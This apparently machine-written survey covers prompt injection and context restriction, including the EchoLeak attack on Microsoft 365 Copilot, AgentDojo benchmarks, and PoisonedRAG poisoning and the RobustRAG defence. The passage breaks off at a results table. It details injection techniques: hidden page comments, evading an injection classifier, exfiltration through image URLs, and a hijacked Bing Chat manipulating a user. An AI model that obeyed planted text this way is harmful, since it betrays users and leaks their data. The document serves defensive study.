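# Prompt injection and context contamination as reasons to restrict what a model reads

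## How untrusted text steers a model, and the ways to limit what it reads

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in material that the software will give the model, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in an email, a web page or another document that the model reads while doing a legitimate task. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models connected to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment service, because they can use those tools to act on the planted instructions.

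Some defences train models to ignore injected instructions, and others try to detect them. Context restriction instead limits which information reaches the model. This also limits what the model can do, since an assistant cannot answer an email it cannot read. How much protection the restriction gives depends on how text enters a model and how the model processes it.

### The context and the agent loop

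A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces an output: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any retrieved documents and tool results. Software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers that represent words or pieces of words, and the model computes a likely next token from all the tokens before it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, including its output.

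*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software adds the user's request to the end of a list that already holds the standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and a note on the current working folder, then sends the whole list to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to display a file. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces its answer. When the user writes a new message, the software sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with it.

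Each new prompt in Codex therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This saves computation because the system can reuse its work on the unchanged part. It also means that a sentence planted in the fifth file the agent opens is still in the input at the sixtieth step. This is called context contamination. The context contains untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered, and that content can influence every later step, whether through instructions or merely through false facts.

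When the token count passes a threshold, Codex shortens its context by replacing the list with a smaller one that represents the conversation so far, a step called compaction. Bolin presents this as a way to save room. It does not defend against an attacker, because the smaller list may still contain the contamination.

OpenAI's interface also gives every item in the list a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant, and Bolin says they indicate how much weight the content should have. Weight is a matter of degree, so a model trained to favour the developer's sentence over a conflicting one in a retrieved file will usually do so, but there is no separate component that checks where a sentence came from and blocks it from being treated as an instruction.

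### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate text. The text contained an instruction to ignore the request and print something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained why the trick was a security problem. Developers were building products by appending the user's input to their own instruction, so anyone who controlled the input could try to override the instruction.

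He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form, such as a username. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database runs it, which may delete a whole table of records. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains.

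Willison wanted language models to receive instructions and data through separate channels, but he did not know whether anyone could build this. One GPT-3 variant already accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, and injections in the input field still worked. Within the week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added to his original post that the two-channel solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

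The UK's National Cyber Security Centre returned to the comparison with SQL injection in December 2025, mainly to warn against it. David C, its technical director for platforms research, had noticed that web security specialists tended to assume the two problems were alike. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he writes that a parameterised query prevents the database engine from ever interpreting the input as an instruction. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". Detection, special training and markers around untrusted passages all try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that lacks one. They can make an attack less likely, but he thinks prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection can. Google, which builds language models into its Workspace office software,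 likewise says that indirect injection is not a problem to solve once and move on from.

### Planted instructions in tests and on the public web

In Goodside's examples, the person typing was also the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions into comments in a page's source code, which a browser does not display. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, asked about the user's work and name, and then pressed the user to follow a link with a code that it claimed to have made from the name. The planted text had only set the goal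 of persuading the user without raising suspicion, and the model generated the method itself.

Other planted texts led Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or to leave *The New York Times* out of its answers. The chat interface ended the session when a user typed certain prompts, but the model followed the same prompts when it read them in a page.

Greshake and colleagues also built test applications on GPT-4. When an email assistant opened a malicious message, it read the user's address book and forwarded the message, spreading it like a computer worm. In another test, an injection made an assistant save part of the attack to its long-term memory. That note remained after a reset cleared the assistant's context. The assistant then behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation, when it began following the injected instructions again.

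These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but the researchers did not measure how often they succeed. They used local pages and mock data to avoid endangering real users. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less effective when the planted text was part of a larger application.

Google looked for prompt injection outside the laboratory by searching for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for well-known phrasings, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each candidate, and checked what remained by hand. Most matches from a simple search were teaching material about prompt injection. The real cases included pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests from site owners about how to summarise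 their pages, and a good deal of marketing meant to make assistants recommend one business over others. One site lured AI readers onto a page that never finishes loading. A few texts were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on the user's machine if an agent had run them. Google considered the malicious texts crude, and mostly experiments or pranks by individuals.

Between November 2025 and February 2026 the malicious category grew by 32%. That figure is hard to interpret because Google gave no absolute counts, so the category could have started from a few dozen pages or many thousands. The scan would also miss injections with unfamiliar phrasing, and Common Crawl leaves out sites with login walls, which excludes most social media. It does not cover private email either, where an attacker with a particular victim in mind would probably start. *Indirect Prompt Injection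 in the Wild* (2026) widens the search somewhat by adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They supplied 3,346 more snapshots with at least one suspicious phrase, before any check of whether the phrase was a real injection.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's study and another from the same week by the security company Forcepoint, describes the open web as steadily filling with traps. Google is more cautious, reporting that it has not yet seen advanced attacks in significant numbers, though it expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. For now, the case for restricting what a model reads therefore rests more on what attackers can do than on the attacks found in web scans.

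### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The most common test environment is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings for agents: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging group, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 pairs. In the first version, the four settings had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs in total. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations.

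The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, an ordinary program checks the simulated world to see whether the bill is paid and whether the code has left the mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Two of the resulting figures recur throughout the research. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. For example, an invented agent in the bank setting solves 12 of the 16 tasks when nobody attacks, a benign utility of 75%, and carries out the attacker's goal in 36 of the 144 pairs, an attack success rate of 25%. Adding a defence that discards most incoming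 text cuts successful attacks by about four fifths, to 7 pairs (about 5%), but also cuts completed tasks by a third, to 8 (50%).

A model's attack success rate can mislead unless it is read alongside how well the model does its ordinary tasks. In the AgentDojo tests, attacks on Command R+ succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the model completed only 25% of its ordinary tasks. GPT-4o completed 69% of them, and about 48% of the attacks on it succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked.

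The success rate also depends on the attack. Against GPT-4o, a blunt demand to ignore previous instructions succeeded about 5% of the time, while a message posing as an important note from the user succeeded about half the time. A developer who had tested only the blunt version would have thought the system nearly safe. Researchers therefore ask for defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimises against the defence under test.

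Attacks written for a specific model can succeed far more often than standard ones. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described tests of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The model was at the time among the most resistant to the benchmark's standard attacks, and the strongest of these succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others to test them. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without adjustment. Other researchers have since taken a similar approach to twelve published defences.

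A success rate on fixed attacks is thus a lower bound on what a determined attacker can achieve. It also usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker can send many emails. If each of 100 emails has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent. When CAISI repeated five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas equal and independent chances would have brought it almost to 100%. Some goals evidently stay hard to achieve even after repeated attempts. Still, stopping 99% of attacks is too little to protect a bank account, though it would be good enough for a spam filter.

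AgentDojo may also understate how much a defence limits an agent's ability to complete its tasks. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a safety filter for agents, describes a newer benchmark called AgentDyn with longer tasks, plans that change along the way and helpful instructions from third parties. A system that ignores every instruction it finds in a document would fail tasks that require following one.

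### Five ways to restrict a context

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a hotel for a business trip. The agent can search the web, read the user's mailbox and pay by card. One of the hotel reviews it might read contains planted instructions.

The simplest restriction is to exclude sources. The agent reads only the listings of the company's own travel agency. An attacker would then have to get the injected text into those listings, which may be difficult. The drawback is that the user misses any hotel the agency does not list.

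The software can instead cut or rewrite the text before the model receives it. It might pass on each hotel's name, price and star rating and drop the reviews. Even a filter that removed only invisible comments would have stopped the pages that Greshake and colleagues prepared for Bing Chat. Filtering out instructions written in ordinary prose is much harder. The same researchers point out that a filtering model capable enough to recognise a disguised instruction may also be capable of following it, while a simpler one may miss it. They had made Bing Chat decode and obey an instruction written in Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits.

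Context isolation keeps the reviews whole but has a separate model read them. This reader has few or no tools and may return only a limited result, such as the number of one hotel on a list. The planner, which chooses the actions, never sees the reviews. A planted instruction to forward the user's mail therefore reaches a model that cannot send any. But Debenedetti and colleagues note that this design would still be vulnerable to an injection meant only to change the answer. If a planted review causes the reader to pick a certain hotel, the planner will book that hotel even though every component worked as intended.

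Deleting untrusted text after use limits how long it can influence the model. For example, once the agent has chosen a hotel, the software removes the review pages from the context before the next step, or starts each new request with an empty context. AgentDojo does not test long sessions with several requests, but Debenedetti and colleagues describe the attack to expect in them, which uses planted instructions to wait until a later task provides the right tools. Deletion would remove those instructions before the later task. It cannot undo anything the agent did while the text was present, and any copies in long-term memory would also have to be deleted.

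Finally, the designer can withhold private data. The agent receives the dates, the city and the budget but has no access to the mailbox, and the payment page fills in the card number without showing it to the model. The planted review still reaches the model and may well take control of it. The attacker can then get the wrong hotel booked, but cannot extract the user's emails because the model never had them.

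Restricting actions differs from these measures in that the model may read anything, but software outside it limits what it can do. Examples include a rule that the user must approve every payment and the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on GPT-4o. With the filter, the model first names the tools it will need, based only on the user's request, and only those tools remain available once it starts reading. An agent asked to summarise emails can then open messages but cannot send any. The filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many of the benchmark's user tasks only require reading while the attacks require writing. It does not work when one tool's output determines which tool must come next. It also does not help when the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases.

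David C thinks designers should put more of their effort into fixed rules that constrain what the system does, "rather than just attempting to prevent malicious content reaching the LLM". He also passes on a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, the author of a hotel review has no right to spend the user's money, so under this principle the agent loses that right as soon as it opens the review, and a component that has not read the review has to make the payment.

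## EchoLeak: one email in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search results

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a company's data by sending one email to one of its employees. The attack used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which answers questions using the employee's mail, files and chats. The employee did not have to open the email. Aim named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

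### Discovery, repair and damage

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot works internally. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further related problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, dates the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix, and attributed it partly to the time Microsoft needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

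EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft rated the flaw critical in its advisory but said that no attacker had exploited it, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation three days after publication, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record. Aim knew of no victims either. Most of this evidence depends on Microsoft's own account, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers and outsiders can hardly check the logs.

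The record contains only one sentence about the flaw, so nearly everything public about how the attack worked comes from Aim, which sells protection against such attacks. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

### How the email reached the model

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, a search component looks for relevant passages in the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Copilot then places those passages in the model's context with the question.

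Suppose an employee asks Copilot how parental leave works. Weeks earlier, an outsider sent her an email containing a passage about leave, followed by instructions. She may never have read it, but the search component finds that it resembles her question and puts it in the context beside the company's leave policy. Because the search component selects what the model reads, the attacker could influence the selection by writing about subjects that employees commonly ask about.

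Many search components of this kind represent each passage as a list of numbers, with passages of similar meaning close together, and retrieve the passages closest to the question. Microsoft has not published how Copilot searches. In the discoverers' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) assumes a similar method. An email on one subject would then be retrieved for only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many everyday office subjects, expecting the software to split it into separately searchable pieces. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often an ordinary employee's question would have set off the attack.

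EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to open or click on anything, but the victim does have to use Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* points out that in Aim's demonstration video, the user asks about a subject that the attacker's email mentions. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which makes the attack sound more automatic than it was.

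Microsoft used a classifier to block injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if to the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Once in the context, the instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address.

Two output controls should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. The user's browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The researchers had Copilot include an image in its answer, which made the browser contact the Teams service. That service then passed the request to their server with the stolen data in the address. The email also told the model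 not to mention it as a source, so the user would have seen no sign of the attack except perhaps a broken image.

Anything in the context could leak, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot retrieved. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

### The lethal trifecta

On the day Aim published, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as another instance of what he calls the lethal trifecta. Five days later he explained the idea at length in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Since nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, he advises users to avoid the combination. Meta later developed this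 idea into its Agents Rule of Two.

EchoLeak needed all three. If Copilot had lacked access to private data, the planted email could still have taken over the answer, but there would have been nothing worth stealing. Copilot would also have lost most of its purpose, because it could not have found a contract, summarised last week's correspondence or said what a colleague had decided.

A company can withhold some of the private data instead. Administrators can attach sensitivity labels to files and emails and block Copilot from processing the contents of anything with a given label. In EchoLeak, this would have protected only the labelled documents. The protection also doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files outside two of Microsoft's storage services. Employees also lose Copilot's help with the labelled documents, which may be the ones they most need to search.

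Blocking Copilot's external communication would have kept the data inside the company even after the model obeyed the email. Users would have lost web images and clickable links to outside sites, a fairly small loss for an assistant that mainly answers questions about internal documents. An agent that books travel or replies to customers would lose much more.

It is hard to know when a system can no longer communicate with the outside. Copilot could not send email on its own, and Microsoft had restricted both links and images, yet displaying an answer was enough to contact an outside server. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, because any tool that makes a web request can carry data away. The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, so closing these routes does not prevent false answers. An email that cannot steal a supplier's bank details could still make Copilot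 give the wrong ones, much as Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

Removing untrusted content would have prevented both the theft and any false answer based on that email, because the model would never have read it. But Copilot would then have had to ignore everything outsiders write, which in most offices includes requests from customers and suppliers.

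### Excluding external email

The narrowest version of that restriction is to keep external email out of Copilot's search results. It is unclear whether a company could have done this in early 2025, because Aim's own pages contradict each other. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page, says that Office lets organisations configure Copilot not to use external emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options.

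In May 2026, a year after the repair, Microsoft announced a control that lets administrators stop Copilot from citing, summarising or drawing on email from outside senders. Employees still receive these messages and can read them as before. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes the control as part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of rules that administrators use to control where company data goes. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2026) gave the aim as reducing the risk that untrusted content influences Copilot's responses. The control is off by default. Microsoft has offered it as a preview since June 2026 and has postponed general release to June 2027.

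Office 365 IT Pros, a site for administrators, tried the preview in July. Its article *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the service compares the sender's domain with a list of the company's own domains. When the tester asked Copilot for a message from Google about payments, Copilot could not find it, although it was still in the inbox. The rule also applies to messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so an employee who repeats an earlier question may get a different answer.

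This check would have stopped EchoLeak even if the classifier missed it, because the check depends only on the sender's domain, which careful phrasing cannot change. This is a deduction, since the original attack no longer works and cannot be run against the new control. Reddy and Gujral reach the same conclusion, writing that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown external senders never inform answers about internal projects. However, their theoretical table of defences marks a rule of using internal sources by default as failing against the final, zero-click theft. That mark makes sense only if the attacker's text has entered by another route.

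As Microsoft describes the control, it covers only email and checks only the sender's domain, so Copilot could still read an outsider's text that arrives by other routes. An employee may forward a supplier's message to a colleague, and the forwarded copy has an internal sender. An outsider may share a document, or break into an employee's account and write from there.

Excluding external email makes Copilot less useful for ordinary questions. If a purchasing manager asks whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date, Copilot needs the supplier's email to answer. Without it, Copilot can consult only what colleagues have written, and may repeat an old date from an internal note. In large groups, up to five separate Microsoft 365 installations can declare that they trust one another, but the control still treats email between them as external. Office 365 IT Pros suggest applying the rule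 only to likely targets, such as executives, using a feature called administrative units. Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, before the preview, listed those units as unsupported for Copilot rules, so administrators would need to check that this works.

Reddy and Gujral propose a less drastic arrangement. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and read external ones only when the user explicitly asked, without mixing the two in one answer. The purchasing manager could then ask for a summary of the supplier's latest email, and the context would contain no internal documents for an instruction planted in that email to leak. The software would also have to leave out the earlier conversation, which EchoLeak could steal too. The manager still could not ask Copilot to compare the supplier's quote with the department's budget, because that requires both kinds of text in the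 same context.

### What Microsoft changed, and its layers of defence

Microsoft has said little about the fix. It told Fortune that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of protection. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from incoming external content. If so, part of the fix limits what the model reads, though it would still read the email's ordinary prose.

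In July 2025 Microsoft described its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. Its defences aim to prevent injections, detect them and limit the damage. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and it prefers deterministic defences where possible. It considers reliable detection of injections an unsolved research problem, so it designs its systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

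Several of Microsoft's measures limit what the model reads. The sensitivity labels and the new email control apply fixed rules once an administrator has set them up. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection classifier, estimates whether a text is an attack, and the application can then block it. Since July 2026, Microsoft has also offered a similar check at an earlier stage, in its email security product Defender for Office 365 (Microsoft, 2026). Defender quarantines messages that it identifies with high confidence as prompt injection. This check is on by default for customers with the more expensive plans.

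Spotlighting, another of Microsoft's techniques, leaves the untrusted text in the context. The software puts markers around the text or between its words, or encodes it, and tells the model not to obey any instructions in that text. Microsoft classes spotlighting as a probabilistic defense.

Microsoft uses fixed rules to block known ways of smuggling data out, such as images and certain untrusted links. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft requires similar approval for other actions that could change content or send it out, and says it has removed outgoing channels that Copilot does not need.

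By default, Copilot's limits on reading untrusted content depend on detection, and the fixed rule about external senders applies only if an administrator turns it on. The fixed rules that apply by default mostly restrict output. Security researcher Johann Rehberger gives a reason for this in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an account of a later Copilot flaw (CVE-2026-24299). Copilot has two parts of the trifecta by default, and he considers the outgoing channel the only part that a vendor can realistically control. This seems slightly too strong, because the external-email rule lets a company control one large source of untrusted text if it accepts worse answers.

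In June 2026 Microsoft wrote that security cannot depend solely on probabilistic measures. It advises designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it. As an alternative, it recommends information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts its use accordingly, as Microsoft's research system FIDES does.

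## PoisonedRAG and RobustRAG: false documents, and answering from each document separately

The EchoLeak email entered Copilot's context because the search component ranked it as relevant to an employee's question. That email carried instructions, but a document can also mislead a model by stating something false. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how often a few false documents change a model's answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model reads each document in a separate context and software combines the answers. For some questions, they can prove that one false document will not make the final answer wrong, whatever the document contains.

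### How a false document gets into the context

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Copilot also uses, the system scores stored passages by how well they match the user's question and puts the k highest-scoring passages in the model's context. Zou and colleagues mostly used k = 5, and Xiang and colleagues used k = 10.

Retrieval already severely restricts context. With k = 5, the model reads only five passages from a collection of 2.7 million. But the retriever selects passages only by how well they match the question, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true.

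In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a false answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add passages to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but cannot read the rest of the collection or query the model. In the basic version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever.

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough to enter the top k for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and a model with only this passage in its context must give the false answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues tested what happens when a passage meets only one. Copies of the question took all five places in the context, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time, because the copies contained no answer. Passages that only stated the false answer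 took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages that combined the question with the false answer succeeded 97% of the time.

Those figures are for Natural Questions, a set of questions with 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. The researchers also used HotpotQA, with 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web passages. They chose 100 questions from each set and planted five passages per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions respectively, and GPT-4 to 97%, 93% and 92%. Without the attack, PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% correctly.

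A larger collection gave little protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time, presumably because a planted passage only has to outrank the few passages that closely match the same question. The attack was also hard to notice, because the planted passages entered the context for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of those answers.

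Later research suggests that these rates are too high for many real systems. *Confundo* (2026) points out that such systems process documents before storing them, and that earlier attacks work only when this step leaves the planted text intact, as it may with a short document. If the software splits a planted document, the part that matches the question may be separated from the false answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the standard question sets. But more elaborate RAG designs, including agents, remained vulnerable.

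Newer attacks need fewer planted passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that plants one text per question and outperforms earlier methods. The attack in *InceptionRAG* (2026) used a single pair of planted documents and succeeded more than 91% of the time on Natural Questions and more than 92% on HotpotQA.

### Retrieving fewer passages, or more

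In the main PoisonedRAG tests, five planted passages per question filled 89% to 100% of the five places in the model's context, so the model had almost nothing true to read. To test smaller shares of false text, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages in the context were planted. One planted passage produced the false answer 44% to 54% of the time, depending on the question set. Two produced it 64% to 76% of the time, and five produced it at least 99% of the time.

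A single false passage thus determined the answer about half the time when the other four were clean. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small, compressed model. The attack succeeded in 35.7% of cases with one corrupted passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, so the first had the largest effect.

Retrieving fewer passages may not be safer, even though each one is a chance for an attacker. A passage written for a particular question will usually rank near the top, so retrieving fewer removes the clean passages first. In *TRIS* (2026), after an attack on Natural Questions, none of the genuine passages that the test looked for were in the top five, but 68% were still in the top fifty. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), five documents aimed at one question reduced a reliability score for the top ten results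 from 0.663 to zero. Those five documents made up about 0.1% of a collection of scientific texts.

Retrieving more passages helps when the number of planted ones is fixed. In the PoisonedRAG tests, the attack's success rate fell once k, the number of passages retrieved, exceeded five, because every further passage was clean. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) also predicts that additional clean passages will dilute an attack, though it does not measure the effect on answers. But even at k = 50, when about one passage in ten was false, PoisonedRAG succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA. Planting more passages raised the rate again.

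Some attacks hardly weaken when the model also reads clean passages. The single planted passage in *DenialRAG* (2026) remained effective as the researchers added clean passages and moved it to different positions. A model may therefore read the right answer and still give the wrong one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that a system for construction regulations cited a single planted passage in all 225 attacked answers, usually beside several genuine references.

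A smaller k does help against an attacker who spreads a false claim over several passages that each look fairly harmless. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) found that a larger k let more of these passages into the context and tended to make the attack more successful. The tests included fairly recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Llama was the more cautious of the two and declined to answer more often.

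Lowering k therefore protects against false text that ranks low, but gives more weight to a passage that an attacker has written to rank first. It also reduces accuracy. *MH-RAG-DIVE* (2026) found that RAG systems generally did worse on questions that require several passages, especially when they retrieved only one. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence that filters out suspicious passages, instead raises k, retrieving ten passages rather than five before filtering.

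Published success rates for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, and ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute. *RAGStress* (2026) compared five models that all answered almost perfectly from clean passages and found large differences between them when the passages contained errors. A model's accuracy without any passages did not reliably predict how well it handled false ones.

### One context for each passage

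RobustRAG retrieves ten passages in the usual way, then gives each one to the model in a separate context, along with the user's question. If the user asks for the name of the world's highest mountain, the model produces ten answers, one from each passage. It may reply "I don't know" if a passage doesn't help. A passage that falsely names Mount Fuji can affect only one of the ten answers. Programmers call this approach map-reduce, in which software processes items separately and then combines the results.

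Software that combined the answers by counting identical ones would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different. An attacker could also exploit a careless method, for example by planting a passage that makes the model repeat "Fuji" many times. Xiang and colleagues therefore developed two methods that combine the answers while limiting how much any one passage can contribute.

With keyword aggregation, the software extracts the important words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards keywords below a threshold, and the model then writes a final answer from the question and the remaining keywords without seeing any passages. In the short-answer tests, the threshold was 20% of the number of usable answers, capped at three. With ten usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so "Fuji" is discarded if only the answer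 from the planted passage contains it.

Decoding aggregation combines the model's predictions as it writes each token. The model calculates the probabilities of all possible next tokens separately for each passage. The software adds up each token's probabilities and normally chooses the token with the highest total. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, one corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the clean passages give "Everest" 6.5 and "K2" 1.2, a corrupted passage can raise "K2" only to 2.2. For longer texts, where the top token's lead is often small, the software can instead use the token that the model would have chosen without any passages, because an attacker cannot influence that token's probability.

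### The voting guarantee

The guarantee is easiest to follow with multiple-choice questions, where each passage produces one vote or none. Suppose the system retrieves eight passages, six leading to the right answer and two to a wrong one. An attacker who gets one false passage into the top eight adds a vote for the wrong answer and pushes out the lowest-ranked clean passage. In the worst case, that passage supported the right answer, so the vote becomes 5 to 3 and the right answer still wins. Two false passages can tie the vote at 4 to 4, so the guarantee no longer holds.

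In general, if the right answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, each false passage can reduce the lead by two, so the right answer is safe from k′ false passages if a − b > 2k′. Xiang and colleagues calculate this more precisely, because they know that the false passages would push out the k′ lowest-ranked clean ones. They remove those passages and check whether the right answer's remaining lead is greater than k′. If the two lowest-ranked passages had led to "I don't know", replacing them would not have cost the right answer any votes.

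The same reasoning extends to written answers. For each question, the researchers work out every answer that RobustRAG could produce if an attacker controlled k′ passages. They can do this because the attacker can change only the keywords or tokens whose totals are close to a threshold. They score all the answers and take the lowest score as the guarantee. If even the worst answer is correct, they count the question towards what they call certifiable accuracy.

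This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence, which makes it much stronger than a good result against a fixed set of attacks. But it assumes that at most k′ of the retrieved passages are corrupted and, in its main form, that the attacker can add passages but not alter the clean ones. If the attacker can choose which passages to replace, certifiable accuracy falls. In one test of keyword aggregation, it fell from 38% to 28%.

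Calculating the guarantee requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. Researchers have both for a test set, but a company running RobustRAG has neither when a customer asks a new question. The company can therefore use certifiable accuracy to estimate how often answers to similar questions would be safe, but not to determine whether a particular answer is safe.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

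Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about current events from RealtimeQA, using ten Google Search passages per question. In the attack shown here, they followed the PoisonedRAG approach but planted only one false passage among the ten, repeating its text ten times to strengthen the attack. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model and method | Correct, no attack | Guaranteed correct | Correct under attack | Attacker's answer |
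|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary RAG | 69 | 0 | 16 | 80 |
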